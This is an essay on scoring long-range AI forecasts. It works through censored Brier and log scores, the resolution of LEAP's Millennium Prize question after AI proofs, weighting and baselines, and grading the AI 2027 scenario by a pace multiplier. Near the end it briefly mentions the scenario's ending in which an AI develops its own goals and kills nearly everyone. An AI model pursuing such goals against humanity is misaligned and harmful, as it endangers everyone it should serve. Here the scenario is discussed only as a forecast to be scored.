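At the end of 2028, the automated coder hasn't arrived, and only two of the five dates have passed. On those two, A has a mean Brier score of $(0.10^2 + 0.30^2)/2 = 0.05$ and B has 0.00145. B looks about 34 times better at this point, but A will be far ahead six months later.

Both calculations are correct. Scores on the first two dates can only penalise the forecasters for expecting an early arrival, and A thought one more likely than B did. A's higher probabilities for 2030, 2035 and 2050 do not yet count towards the score. A forecaster who had said "never" would have a perfect score of 0 on the same two dates.

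The ratio of 34 also overstates the evidence. Both scores are small beside the 0.25 that anyone gets by always saying 50%. A better measure is the probability each forecaster gave to nothing happening by the end of 2028, which is what has been observed so far. A gave this 0.70 and B gave it 0.95, a ratio of 1.36, or 0.44 bits in B's favour. An observer who had trusted the two equally should now trust B slightly more, at 58% to 42%.

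When the event occurs in mid-2029, the same method gives a final score consistent with the interim one. Of the probability A had left at the end of 2028, 29% (0.20/0.70) was on 2029–2030. For B, the share was 11% (0.10/0.95). The ratio of these shares is worth 1.44 bits to A. Subtracting B's earlier lead of 0.44 bits leaves A ahead by one bit, as in the table. An interim likelihood score is part of the final score, and later events add to it.

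A forecast of a date is right-censored if it is scored before the event has happened. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) defines right-censoring as knowing only that the event had not happened up to a certain time. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with such cases. Its classic example is a medical trial that ends while some patients are still alive.

### Why tallies of settled questions lean early

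Interim scores favoured B in that example, but a tally over many milestones can easily be biased in the opposite direction. When a milestone is reached early, the forecasts for all later dates can be scored at once, because something that has happened by 2028 has also happened by 2035. Until then, only the forecasts for dates that have passed can be scored.

Suppose A and B forecast 100 different milestones, and each gives every milestone the same probabilities they gave the automated coder. Suppose also that B's probabilities exactly match how often such milestones arrive. By the end of 2028, five have arrived. Someone then scores the question "Will it arrive by the end of 2035?" for every milestone where the answer is known. Those are the five that have arrived, so every answer is yes. A, who said 75%, scores 0.0625, and B, who said 40%, scores 0.36.

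By the end of 2035, 40 milestones have arrived and 60 have not. A's average is now 0.3625 and B's is 0.24. The interim tally ranked the wrong forecaster first because it could include only milestones that had already arrived, so anyone who had given every milestone a 100% chance would have come first in it.

The website AI Forecast Ledger grades prominent public predictions about AI. In September 2026, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 forecasts, of which one had come true, four had missed and six were open and "not counted until settled". The five settled forecasts were about 2021 or 2025, so their deadlines had all passed and the count was not biased towards hits or misses. The six open forecasts could bias later counts towards hits, because a forecast that comes true early can be counted immediately, while a miss can't be counted until its deadline.

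The easiest remedy is to score a question only after its deadline has passed, even if the answer was known years before. This is fair but slow, and for a deadline such as 2050 it leaves out everything learned in the meantime.

Survival analysis offers a faster remedy. For an event that has happened, the forecaster's score is minus the logarithm of the probability density at its date. For one that has not happened by the review date $c$, it is

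$$-\log\left(1 - F(c)\right)$$

This calculation gave 0.70 and 0.95. Every milestone counts at every review, whether or not it has arrived. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) proves that the combined rule is strictly proper.

Other scores can be adapted in a similar way. Jonkers and Van Wallendael (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, say the scorer should first pass the forecast through the censoring and then score the result. At the end of 2028, an observer can see only whether the automated coder came in 2027, came in 2028 or hasn't come yet. A's forecast therefore reduces to 10%, 20% and 70%, and B's to 2%, 3% and 95%. Any proper rule can score those three probabilities. In experiments, scores of this kind ranked the true distribution first under several patterns of censoring, while some rival scores, whose weights depended on the forecast, could rank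 a worse forecast above it.

*Countdown Regression* proposed a censored version of the CRPS and called it proper, but *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) found that it was not, and that false distributions could get better scores than true ones. The censored score has the same flaw as the settled-only tally, because it covers dates after the review only if the event has happened by the review date. For a review at the end of 2028, A's 50% for 2030 would count only if the automated coder had already arrived, which A thinks has a 30% chance. A's expected penalty for 2030 is therefore $0.30 \times 0.5^2 = 0.075$. A could reduce it to zero by claiming 100% instead.

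All these methods assume that the date observation stops is unrelated to how close the event is. Jonkers and Van Wallendael's proof that their rule is proper for random censoring relies on a version of this assumption. The assumption fails if a forecaster abandons a log when it starts to look embarrassing, or if a keeper schedules a review because of exciting news. Fixing the review dates in advance and having someone else carry out the reviews makes the assumption much safer.

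### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP's panel forecast a milestone that, by most people's understanding, was reached a year later. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven major unsolved problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. Only one had been solved by the time of the survey. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts from 277 experts on whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median probabilities were 10%, 20% and 60%.

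The experts disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues report that, for 2030, a quarter gave 10% or less and another quarter gave at least 50%. Some who gave high numbers cited a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Some who gave low numbers thought that current AI could not produce the new concepts a solution would need.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The proof shows that a smooth flow can develop a point where the speed becomes infinite. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it, and software for the proof-checking language Lean verified the result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of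 the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that AI helped produce the proof and that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified it.

AI has solved a Millennium Prize Problem, but the answer to the LEAP question is yes only if there are "credible reports" by the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. Otherwise, the answer is no.

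On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem "has apparently been settled". On 4 December, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof a moment of enormous historic significance. Read literally, LEAP's rule mentions neither the prize nor the institute's final approval, so these statements may satisfy it. But the institute also said that reaching the "required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous, and that its evaluation would remain unhurried.

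Formal approval of a Navier-Stokes solution by the Clay Institute would take years. According to Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026), a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. The institute may then appoint a committee of at least three people to examine the solution. It can also decline to give a prize if it can't decide who deserves the credit. Approval by the end of 2027 is therefore impossible, and approval by the end of 2030 requires publication by the end of 2028. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only prize problem solved earlier, more than seven years passed between publication and the award. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI will not seek the prize, so the company has less reason to publish quickly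 in a journal.

At least one forecaster, Dan Mayland, had read these rules closely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland, who also worked on LEAP, took "solved" to mean solved according to the Clay Institute, so he gave only 2% for 2027, then 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The table shows the scores for his three probabilities and the experts' three medians under each possible resolution of the question.

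| Resolution | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 | Expert medians | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's statements of 2026 are enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Formal approval comes between 2028 and 2030 | No | Yes | Yes | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Formal approval comes between 2031 and 2040 | No | No | Yes | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nothing qualifies by 2040 | No | No | No | 0.14 | 0.27 |

The mathematics is the same in every row, yet the experts' score ranges from excellent to much worse than 0.25, the score for forecasting 50% every time. A critic of the panel can cite the first row, and a defender can cite the third. The Forecasting Research Institute could prevent this by deciding now what counts as a credible report, before either side has an official score to protect.

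The five mathematicians' vote on whether AI assistance was "substantial" is another source of uncertainty, and they might vote no on Navier–Stokes. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer recalls that everyone expected this problem to be solved next. Quanta Magazine adds that the proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already done everything except make the force acting on the fluid smooth enough. A strict judge could conclude that people would soon have completed the proof without AI. However, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that its AI system produced the proof, and a solution "found by AI" may not need the vote. The Riemann proof could also resolve the question positively if the Navier–Stokes proof does not.

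### The stricter question on Metaculus

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) concerns the same prize problems but also requires that the AI operate independently and that a peer-reviewed mathematics journal publish its proof.

The September proof does not clearly meet the first condition. Metz reports in *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* that OpenAI's researchers passed key ideas between teams of agents. One researcher compared their role to that of a bumble bee carrying pollen. Whether that counts as help depends on what "independently" means, and forecasters could easily disagree about that.

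OpenAI released the proof on its own website, so the second condition still depends on a journal publishing it. Mathematicians NPR interviewed believe the 166-page manuscript is correct but find it very hard to learn from, and one said it would need "some serious re-writing". If a journal publishes it in 2029, the Metaculus question could resolve three years later than a question about the discovery, which could change a forecaster's CRPS by up to three years.

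The discovery of the Navier–Stokes proof has several possible dates. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account that the agents reached their result on 5 September and that checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. The public heard about it on 8 September. A few days make no difference here, but they would if the proof had come at the end of December 2027. A record should specify whether an event's date is the day it happens, is announced or is confirmed.

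*Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) covers who will solve the next problem but not when, and 230 Metaculus forecasters put AI's chance at 38%. A separate Metaculus forecast gave July 2030 as the median date for the next solution by anyone. If the solver and the date were independent, the chance of an AI solution by then would be half of 38%, or 19%, which is close to the LEAP experts' 20%. They probably weren't independent, since powerful AI would make an early solution more likely. Still, the agreement suggests that the experts were not unusually cautious for their time.

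### Scoring a series of updates

In the months before the event, when 14 people had answered the Metaculus question about independent work, the forecast gave a 39% chance of success before 2030. By the time 18 had answered, the chance had fallen to 27% and the median had moved from December 2033 to August 2035. If the question resolves before 2030, the revision will have worsened the Brier score for that date from 0.37 to 0.54. A scorer has to decide how much weight to give each version of the forecast.

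Scorers usually average the score over the days a question is open. Metaculus does this to encourage people to keep their forecasts current. But a plain average that starts with a person's first forecast rewards people who wait until the answer is nearly obvious. Some tournaments therefore use the group's average forecast for the days before a person's first forecast. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, point out that this still helps people who wait, because the group usually improves as well.

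One paper proposes giving later days more weight because forecasting gets easier as information accumulates, so a late error is less excusable than an early one. It compares several rules on 498 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament with 9,694 forecasters. The preferred rule, which increases the weight steadily with time, gave superforecasters better scores than the other rules did. This test is partly circular, because earlier research had identified superforecasters by their Brier scores.

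The weight given to each year's forecast can decide which forecaster scores better. Suppose the automated coder arrives in December 2030. Throughout 2027–2030, forecaster A gives a 50% chance that it will arrive by the end of 2030. Forecaster B gives 15% in 2027, 30% in 2028, 70% in 2029 and 95% in 2030. With equal weights, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.33. If the four years are weighted 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, A still scores 0.25 but B improves to 0.20.

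Equal weights are more informative for long-range judgement. Readers who want to know whether people can see ten years ahead will care most about the first entries, but a steadily rising weight gives the second half of the period three-quarters of the score. Scoring forecasts separately by how long before the deadline they were made is better still, with one average for ten years, another for five and another for one.

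The weights should also follow the planned calendar, because an event can end a question early. Suppose a question is due to stay open for four years, and a forecaster sees a 20% chance that the event happens in the first year and no chance after that. If the scorer averages over the days the question was actually open, the first year's forecast gets full weight when the event happens and only a quarter of the weight when it doesn't. The forecaster's best announcement is then

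$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.25} = 0.5$$

An honest 20% would lose to an exaggerated 50%. Dividing by the planned four years in both cases removes the temptation.

### Choosing a baseline

If the event happened in mid-2029, a forecast of 50% for all five dates would score 0.25. A's score of 0.0845 is 66% lower, and B's 0.2296 is only 8% lower. Metaculus uses a similar forecast, which assumes no knowledge, for its Baseline score and acknowledges that it is easy to beat.

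A baseline drawn from history is more demanding, but there may be more than one such baseline. When LEAP's experts answered, people had solved one Millennium Prize Problem in 25 years. If that rate continued, the chance of another solution would be 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. These figures are close to the experts' 10%, 20% and 60%, although the baseline counts solutions by anybody. Mayland rejected this calculation because mathematicians had been working on the problems long before 2000. He put the problems' average age at about 100 years, which gives one solution in roughly 700 problem-years. With six problems left, the chances fall to 2%, 4% and 12% for the same dates.

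If all three dates resolve yes, the experts score 0.54, the first baseline 0.59, and the second 0.89. The experts would then beat the first baseline by 9% and the second by 39%. Someone who chose the baseline now could make the experts look barely better than a simple rate or far better than history.

Other people's forecasts can also serve as the baseline. In one scheme that Metaculus uses, if the outcome is yes, the score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the forecaster's probability to the community's median. A forecaster who gave 80% when the median was 40% gets $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. This adjusts for difficulty, since everybody faces the same question. But according to *Scoring Rules*, a comparison with the community's average Brier score encourages people to answer only when they think they know more than the crowd. Requiring an answer to every question on a fixed list would prevent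 that.

### When a condition fails

A gave one chance of a two-year take-off if the automated coder arrives early and another if it arrives late. If the coder arrives in mid-2029, the early-arrival forecast resolves by mid-2031 and the late-arrival forecast is void.

Leaving void forecasts out of the scoring doesn't give forecasters a reason to be dishonest. If the condition has probability $c$, a forecaster's expected score is $c$ times what it would be given that the condition holds, so the same answer is still best. This works only if someone decides whether the condition held without regard to the result, because a forecaster who has just missed a date has a reason to claim that it failed, for example that a government had slowed AI down.

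A condition such as "nobody deliberately slows development" can also hold for several years and then fail. If a treaty halted AI work at the end of 2028, voiding both forecasts would discard two years of evidence. The scorer could instead treat the treaty as the end of observation and give A credit for 0.70 and B for 0.95. But governments would be most likely to sign such a treaty when the automated coder seemed close. That breaks the assumption behind censored scores, and it would make B look better when A was about to be proved right. The scorer should therefore separately score each forecaster's probability that the condition will hold, and the keeper should record how near the milestone seemed when the condition failed.

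### How much one event proves

If the automated coder arrived in mid-2029, A would gain one bit over B. An observer who had trusted A and B equally should then trust A twice as much as B, though B would still have a one-in-three chance of being the better forecaster. Averaged over the possible dates, one such milestone would yield 0.66 bits in A's favour if A's distribution is right, and 0.53 bits in B's favour if B's is right. The observer would need seven or eight independent milestones to reach odds of 20 to 1.

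The LEAP result is just as limited. Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so a yes for 2030 would be compatible with perfect calibration. After a yes, an expert who said 50% would score 1.3 bits better than one who said 20%, and 2.3 bits better than one who said 10%. Having 277 experts doesn't make the test stronger, because they were all forecasting the same event. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs don't count as two separate tests either. They came less than eleven weeks apart and probably owe much to the same rapid improvement in AI's mathematical ability, so anyone who foresaw that improvement would have expected both.

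## Measuring a dated scenario against events

A single milestone yields about one bit of evidence, and observers may wait years for it. A scenario that describes the future month by month makes many dated claims, so people can start checking it almost at once. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues complained that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. They wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then each following period until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and did it again.

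In Lifland and Kokotajlo's four-step method, a forecaster writes down a detailed path, waits, and checks whether events are roughly following it or heading somewhere else entirely. If they are roughly following it, the forecaster estimates how fast, and speeds up or slows down the rest of the forecast to match. The forecaster has to check direction before estimating speed. If AI had stalled at programming but learned to do housework, it would make no sense to say the world was moving at 65% of the scenario's speed.

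### Calculating the pace

The pace multiplier is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A value of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving at half the predicted speed.

Take SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The best AI score was 72% at the start of the scenario, which predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the multiplier is

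$$\frac{74.5 - 72}{85 - 72} = \frac{2.5}{13} \approx 0.19$$

The scenario had AI solving 65 more of the problems, and it solved about a dozen more.

A scorer can also compare times instead of amounts. In the scenario, the leading AI company's value rose from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025, roughly two and a half months after publication. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, after about six months, so its pace was about 0.4 times the scenario's.

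Measuring progress by amount and by time gives the same result if the predicted path is a straight line, but many quantities in AI grow exponentially. Suppose a scenario predicts that a quantity will double every three months, rising from 1 to 8 in nine months, but after nine months it has reached only 4. The quantity has made 3/7 of the predicted increase, so its pace by amount is 43%. The scenario had it reaching 4 after six months, so its pace by time is 67%. Measuring by time is better for revising dates, and a record should state which measure it uses.

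### The first grading

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They put overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, but the pace varied widely between measures.

| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Length of coding task that AI completes with 80% reliability | A rising curve, in two versions | 1.04 times the pace of one version, 0.66 times the pace of the other |
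| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, though perhaps not for the largest training run |
| Speed-up of AI software research due to AI | A substantial rise during 2025 | Well behind |

Some of these results are much firmer than others. Companies disclose little about how much computing power they use in training. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that nobody had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they called their uncertainty extremely wide.

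Nobody can directly observe how much AI speeds up research. When the authors wrote the scenario, they overestimated how much AI was already helping. A randomised trial by METR then found that software developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. The authors lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year.

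Revising a scenario's starting value afterwards can change the measured pace of progress. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scenario starts with a speed-up multiplier of 1.15 and predicts 1.40 nine months later, a rise of 0.25. The forecaster later decides that the true figures were 1.00 at the start and 1.19 at the end. Measured from the original start, the multiplier rose by 0.04, which is 16% of the predicted pace. Measured from the revised start, it rose by 0.19, which is 76%.

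The authors measured from the original start and got 17%. One critic took this to mean that the speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted. Kokotajlo answered that the line had risen about as steeply as expected, but from a lower starting point. One of the authors said in a comment on the AI Futures Project blog that the grade was arguably too harsh.

In the invented example, starting 0.15 too low causes a single delay of about five months. Applying a 16% pace to the rest of the forecast turns that into a delay of many years.

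### How the total depends on the method

Seven of the fifteen predictions that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded in February concerned computing power. Averaging all fifteen gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category before combining the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. If the seven compute predictions averaged 100%, the other eight must have averaged 53% for the overall mean to be 75%.

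They made this choice because most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and other indicators measure that more directly. This is sensible, and they published both sets of totals, but the choice would have been more convincing if they had fixed the weights in April 2025.

The two results for coding tasks come from a mistake in a graph. The curve published with the scenario was a shortcut in which each doubling took 15% less time than the one before. Lifland had meant to replace it with a curve from the group's forecasting model, but ran out of time. At the end of 2025, AI progress was slightly ahead of a typical curve from that model but a third slower than the published curve.

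Critics who compare the scenario with new data must also choose which curve to use. In November 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than in METR's tests. It found that from June to October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than the scenario implied. These findings are a good reason to doubt that the tests measure what matters. But the scenario's curve was a forecast of METR's test results, so the OpenAI data can't directly show that the forecast was wrong.

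The result of the next check on this item could also depend on which curve is used. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo gave two figures for the length of task that AI should manage at the end of 2026 if it is keeping pace with the scenario. A curve from the original model gave about three working weeks, and one from their newer model gave about a year. The second is around 17 times as long, so they should choose one before they see the result.

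### The regrading and a later surprise

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario and put the pace at roughly 70–90%, with 75% as its working figure. Since February, it had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, left out a prediction about China's largest AI company for lack of data, and separately estimated the research speed-up from public models and from models companies use internally.

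Dropping old items is defensible when the aim is to estimate the current position, because otherwise one slow summer on SWE-bench would count against the scenario permanently. But dropping them also removed one of the weakest results along with several good ones, so nobody can tell from the two totals how much of the rise from 65% to 75% reflects faster progress. Grading the August data by the February rules as well would have made that clear.

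The worst miss in August was public salience, meaning how much AI is on people's minds. The survey the authors had chosen to measure it showed no progress, although AI seemed much more salient to them than a year earlier. They wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. Perhaps they should have, but forecasters can always find a better measure after the first one gives a bad result. The case for leaving this item out of the multiplier altogether is stronger, because public attention is weak evidence of how soon AI will automate coding. It should still be graded, since it is part of the story.

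Parts of the narrative had also gone wrong. The scenario had China merging its AI projects and prioritizing computing power by mid-2026, but the authors thought they would have heard if this had happened. It also described the leading company as secure against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but they doubted that any company was. The scenario was nearly right about how far Chinese models trailed the best American ones, predicting about six months when the real gap was about seven.

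In the November update, Lifland and colleagues concluded that, if METR was right about Anthropic, the research speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. It had been far behind in both earlier gradings. November 2026 is 19 months after publication, so on this measure the world had covered 24 months of the scenario, a pace of about 126%.

The scenario had AI speeding up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026, whereas the new estimate of 1.7 applies to AI progress as a whole. Suppose half of normal progress comes from better software and half from more computing power, and AI speeds up only the software half. Software research would then have to go 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and 2.4 is more than the scenario's 1.9.

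The estimate is rough. It is based on 11 weeks that four METR researchers spent at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3, in which case the five-month lead would probably become a lag. The lead also covers only one measure, so it doesn't replace the 70–90% figure for the scenario as a whole.

### Converting the pace into a date

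If $t_0$ is the scenario's starting date, $t_s$ the date it gives for a milestone and $m$ the pace multiplier, the revised date is

$$t_0 + \frac{t_s - t_0}{m}$$

The scenario starts in April 2025 and has coding fully automated by about the beginning of 2027, 21 months later. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027. The AI Futures Project's own conversion gives mid-2027. The scenario dates a different milestone, the superhuman coder, to March 2027, which becomes late October 2027 at the same 75% pace.

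| Pace | Source | Coding automated |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | February, lowest total by category | April 2028 |
| 65% | February, headline figure | December 2027 |
| 75% | February, mean of all fifteen predictions; August, working figure | August 2027 |
| 84% | February, median of all fifteen predictions | May 2027 |
| 90% | August, top of the range | March 2027 |

The choice of average alone therefore moves the date by as much as eleven months, using the same evidence from 2025.

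The authors had presented the scenario as faster than most of the futures they considered possible, so a pace below 100% does not mean that they expected too much of AI. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder in April 2025 was 2030. Taken as mid-2030, that is 63 months after publication, compared with 23 in the scenario, which implies a pace of 37%. By the February grading, progress was slower than in the scenario he had helped to write but much faster than he had forecast. Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that such underestimates were common. Todd thinks people would have done well to assume that whatever AI company leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen, a pace of 33% to 100%.

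Kokotajlo gave the pace method little weight in his forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives its three authors' median dates for the automated coder as November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Kokotajlo's was the earliest, and he had moved it one month earlier because of the 75% figure. He found it interesting that the pace method agreed with three others, which extrapolate coding-task length, the speed-up of programmers and company revenue. But the grading uses measures closely related to those, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

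### Whether one multiplier fits the later stages

The formula assumes that the pace so far will continue, but the two gradings suggest that it has already changed. At 65% of the scenario's pace, events in the nine months to the end of 2025 covered 5.9 months of the scenario. At 75%, events in the sixteen months to the end of July 2026 covered 12 months. The last seven of those months therefore covered 6.1 months of the scenario, a pace of nearly 90%, although some of the apparent acceleration comes from the changes in method.

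At the end of July 2026, the scenario had nine months left before the automation of coding. If events moved at 75% of the scenario's pace, coding would be automated at the end of July 2027. At 50%, this would happen at the end of January 2028, and at the 126% implied by November's estimate, in early March 2027.

Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't expect a constant pace. At a steady 65% of the scenario's pace, the take-off from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than fitting within 2027. They expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, so they reran their model and got mid-2028 to mid-2030. That model left out the automation of hardware research, which would shorten the take-off. The steady 65% pace alone gives a take-off of a year and a half, compared with Kokotajlo's own median of about one year and Lifland's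 of about two.

The scenario also contains a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. An early lead or lag relative to the scenario's schedule may therefore grow. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a response to the November update, warns that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can dramatically change when things happen. It treats superintelligence in 2027 as a real possibility but not the baseline.

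The later stages may also depend on things the early ones don't test. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's evidence but argues that it concerns only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often think that the next step, to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, depends on collecting data in other fields, so reaching the automated researcher quickly would not show that they are wrong. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration at Anthropic.

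This is a good objection to using one multiplier for the whole path. A forecaster can reasonably use the pace of coding progress to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, which is the next milestone of the same kind. Forecasting superintelligence requires a separate distribution for the take-off and evidence from outside AI research.

### The 2021 scenario

Before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo had written another dated scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which describes the years up to 2026 one at a time. Its reputation gave readers a reason to take *AI 2027* seriously. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* credits the earlier scenario with predicting the rapid spread of chatbots and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in written steps. Kokotajlo made these predictions more than a year before ChatGPT's release, when they were hard to make.

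Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario also had misses. He has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared at the time. One reviewer later reported this as an admission about *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo pointed out that the newer scenario did not show such propaganda by mid-2026.

A list of hits is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Four striking successes out of six claims would be impressive, but four out of sixty would be much less so. Listing every claim before grading any, which is also the remedy for the Yudkowsky–Hanson debate, would solve this problem. There is also a selection effect, since people still discuss this scenario partly because it turned out well, and few remember the scenarios from 2021 that failed. Correcting for that would require a collection of scenarios from the same year.

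Even a perfect record for Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario would be weak evidence for the second half of *AI 2027*. He regards the newer scenario as more speculative because the 2021 one mostly extended existing trends in AI and followed their effects on society. *AI 2027* does that for about two years, and then the intelligence explosion begins. He said it would be a huge achievement if *AI 2027* looked as accurate in 2029 as the 2021 scenario did when *AI 2027* came out.

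### Objections to scenarios as records

*AI 2027* is graded by its own authors, who choose the measures, decide which items to drop and estimate quantities that nobody can observe. Their defence is that they publish their estimates in a spreadsheet and explain their changes, and the February grading doesn't look self-serving, since they took their headline figure from the lower of their two sets of totals. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was kinder. It found in the autumn of 2025 that the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September, and called the scenario substantially vindicated, with reality about a month behind. But the scenario was only about five months old at the end of August, so events had taken six months to cover five, a pace of 83%. At that pace, the automation of coding would come about four months late.

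Self-grading does more damage where the claims are loose. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, and several readers of the AI Futures Project blog disputed this:

- The scenario said that companies would update their models "frequently". One reader had imagined retraining every day or week and gave the prediction a B or B minus. An author replied that continual learning of that kind comes in early 2027 in the story.
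- The scenario gave its fictional leading company a lead of three to nine months. The authors corrected this to zero to two months, but did not name the company in front, and the reader doubted that there was one.
- The authors marked many statements about the fictional model Agent-1 as mostly correct. Another reader pointed out that, according to the published graph, Agent-1 should handle tasks of between a week and a month, which no real model could do.
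- The authors considered AI's help with biological weapons to be on track, because two companies had raised their official risk levels. A third reader objected that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the higher level, and that studies had focused on novices.

These complaints show how much a verdict of "mostly right" can depend on a sympathetic reader, though none shows that the scenario was badly wrong. The authors noted that their account of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true on publication, so it was an easy prediction. A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading added that whether a model is aligned can't yet be graded like a benchmark score, although the scenario's two endings depend on it.

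Adding vivid detail to a story also makes it less likely to come true, even though it feels more likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and accepted that many specifics would probably be wrong. He recalls putting a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% on the AI developing the goals it has in the story. The team still thought a definite scenario was useful because other people could say where they disagreed with it. They wrote a second ending partly to avoid seeming more confident than they were.

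That is a good argument for writing scenarios, but it doesn't make them scorable. The story omits Lifland's 10% or 20% for the event and gives no probabilities for most of the others. Without them, a grader can tell that something happened late but not whether the authors were overconfident. The separate timelines supplement did give probability distributions, which can be scored in the usual way.

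A future author could combine the two by giving a range of dates for each milestone in the story and a distribution for the pace multiplier. Alexander's description of *AI 2027* as "80th percentile fast" comes close to this, because it implies roughly a 20% chance of a pace of 1 or more. If *AI 2027* had also given a median and a lower bound, and had fixed the items and weights in advance, its forecast could have been scored against the outcomes of 65% and 75%.

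## Judgements that no outcome will settle

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the AI kills nearly everyone. If that happens, nobody will be left to score the scenario. A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if someone eventually applies it, which is impossible for some judgements.

Extinction is the clearest case. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of extinction by 2100 is $p$ and announces $q$. If humanity survives, the Brier score is $q^2$. If it doesn't, there is no score, so the expected penalty is

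$$(1-p)q^2$$

This is smallest when $q = 0$, whatever the forecaster believes, so someone who cared only about the score would always say that extinction is impossible.

Nobody can observe the outcome of a counterfactual, such as how many Americans would have died of Covid-19 in 2020 if the government had imposed a national mask mandate. Comparing two conditional forecasts, one with a mandate and one without, doesn't solve the problem, because governments are more likely to require masks when an epidemic is bad. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives could therefore sensibly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

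Other outcomes will come too late to motivate anyone now. At a real interest rate of 3%, a $100 prize payable at the end of 2100 is worth about $11 today, and most adult forecasters won't live to collect it.

Several methods avoid these problems by scoring people against other people's answers. Those answers can draw only on today's evidence, whereas LEAP's panellists will at least be able to look at the state of AI in 2030 before they vote on it.

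### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose paying forecasters to predict each other:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records in earlier tournaments.
2. The organiser divides them into two groups that cannot see each other's work.
3. Each forecaster studies the question and predicts the median forecast of the other group.
4. When forecasting closes, the organiser calculates both medians and pays each person more the smaller the squared gap between their forecast and the other group's median.

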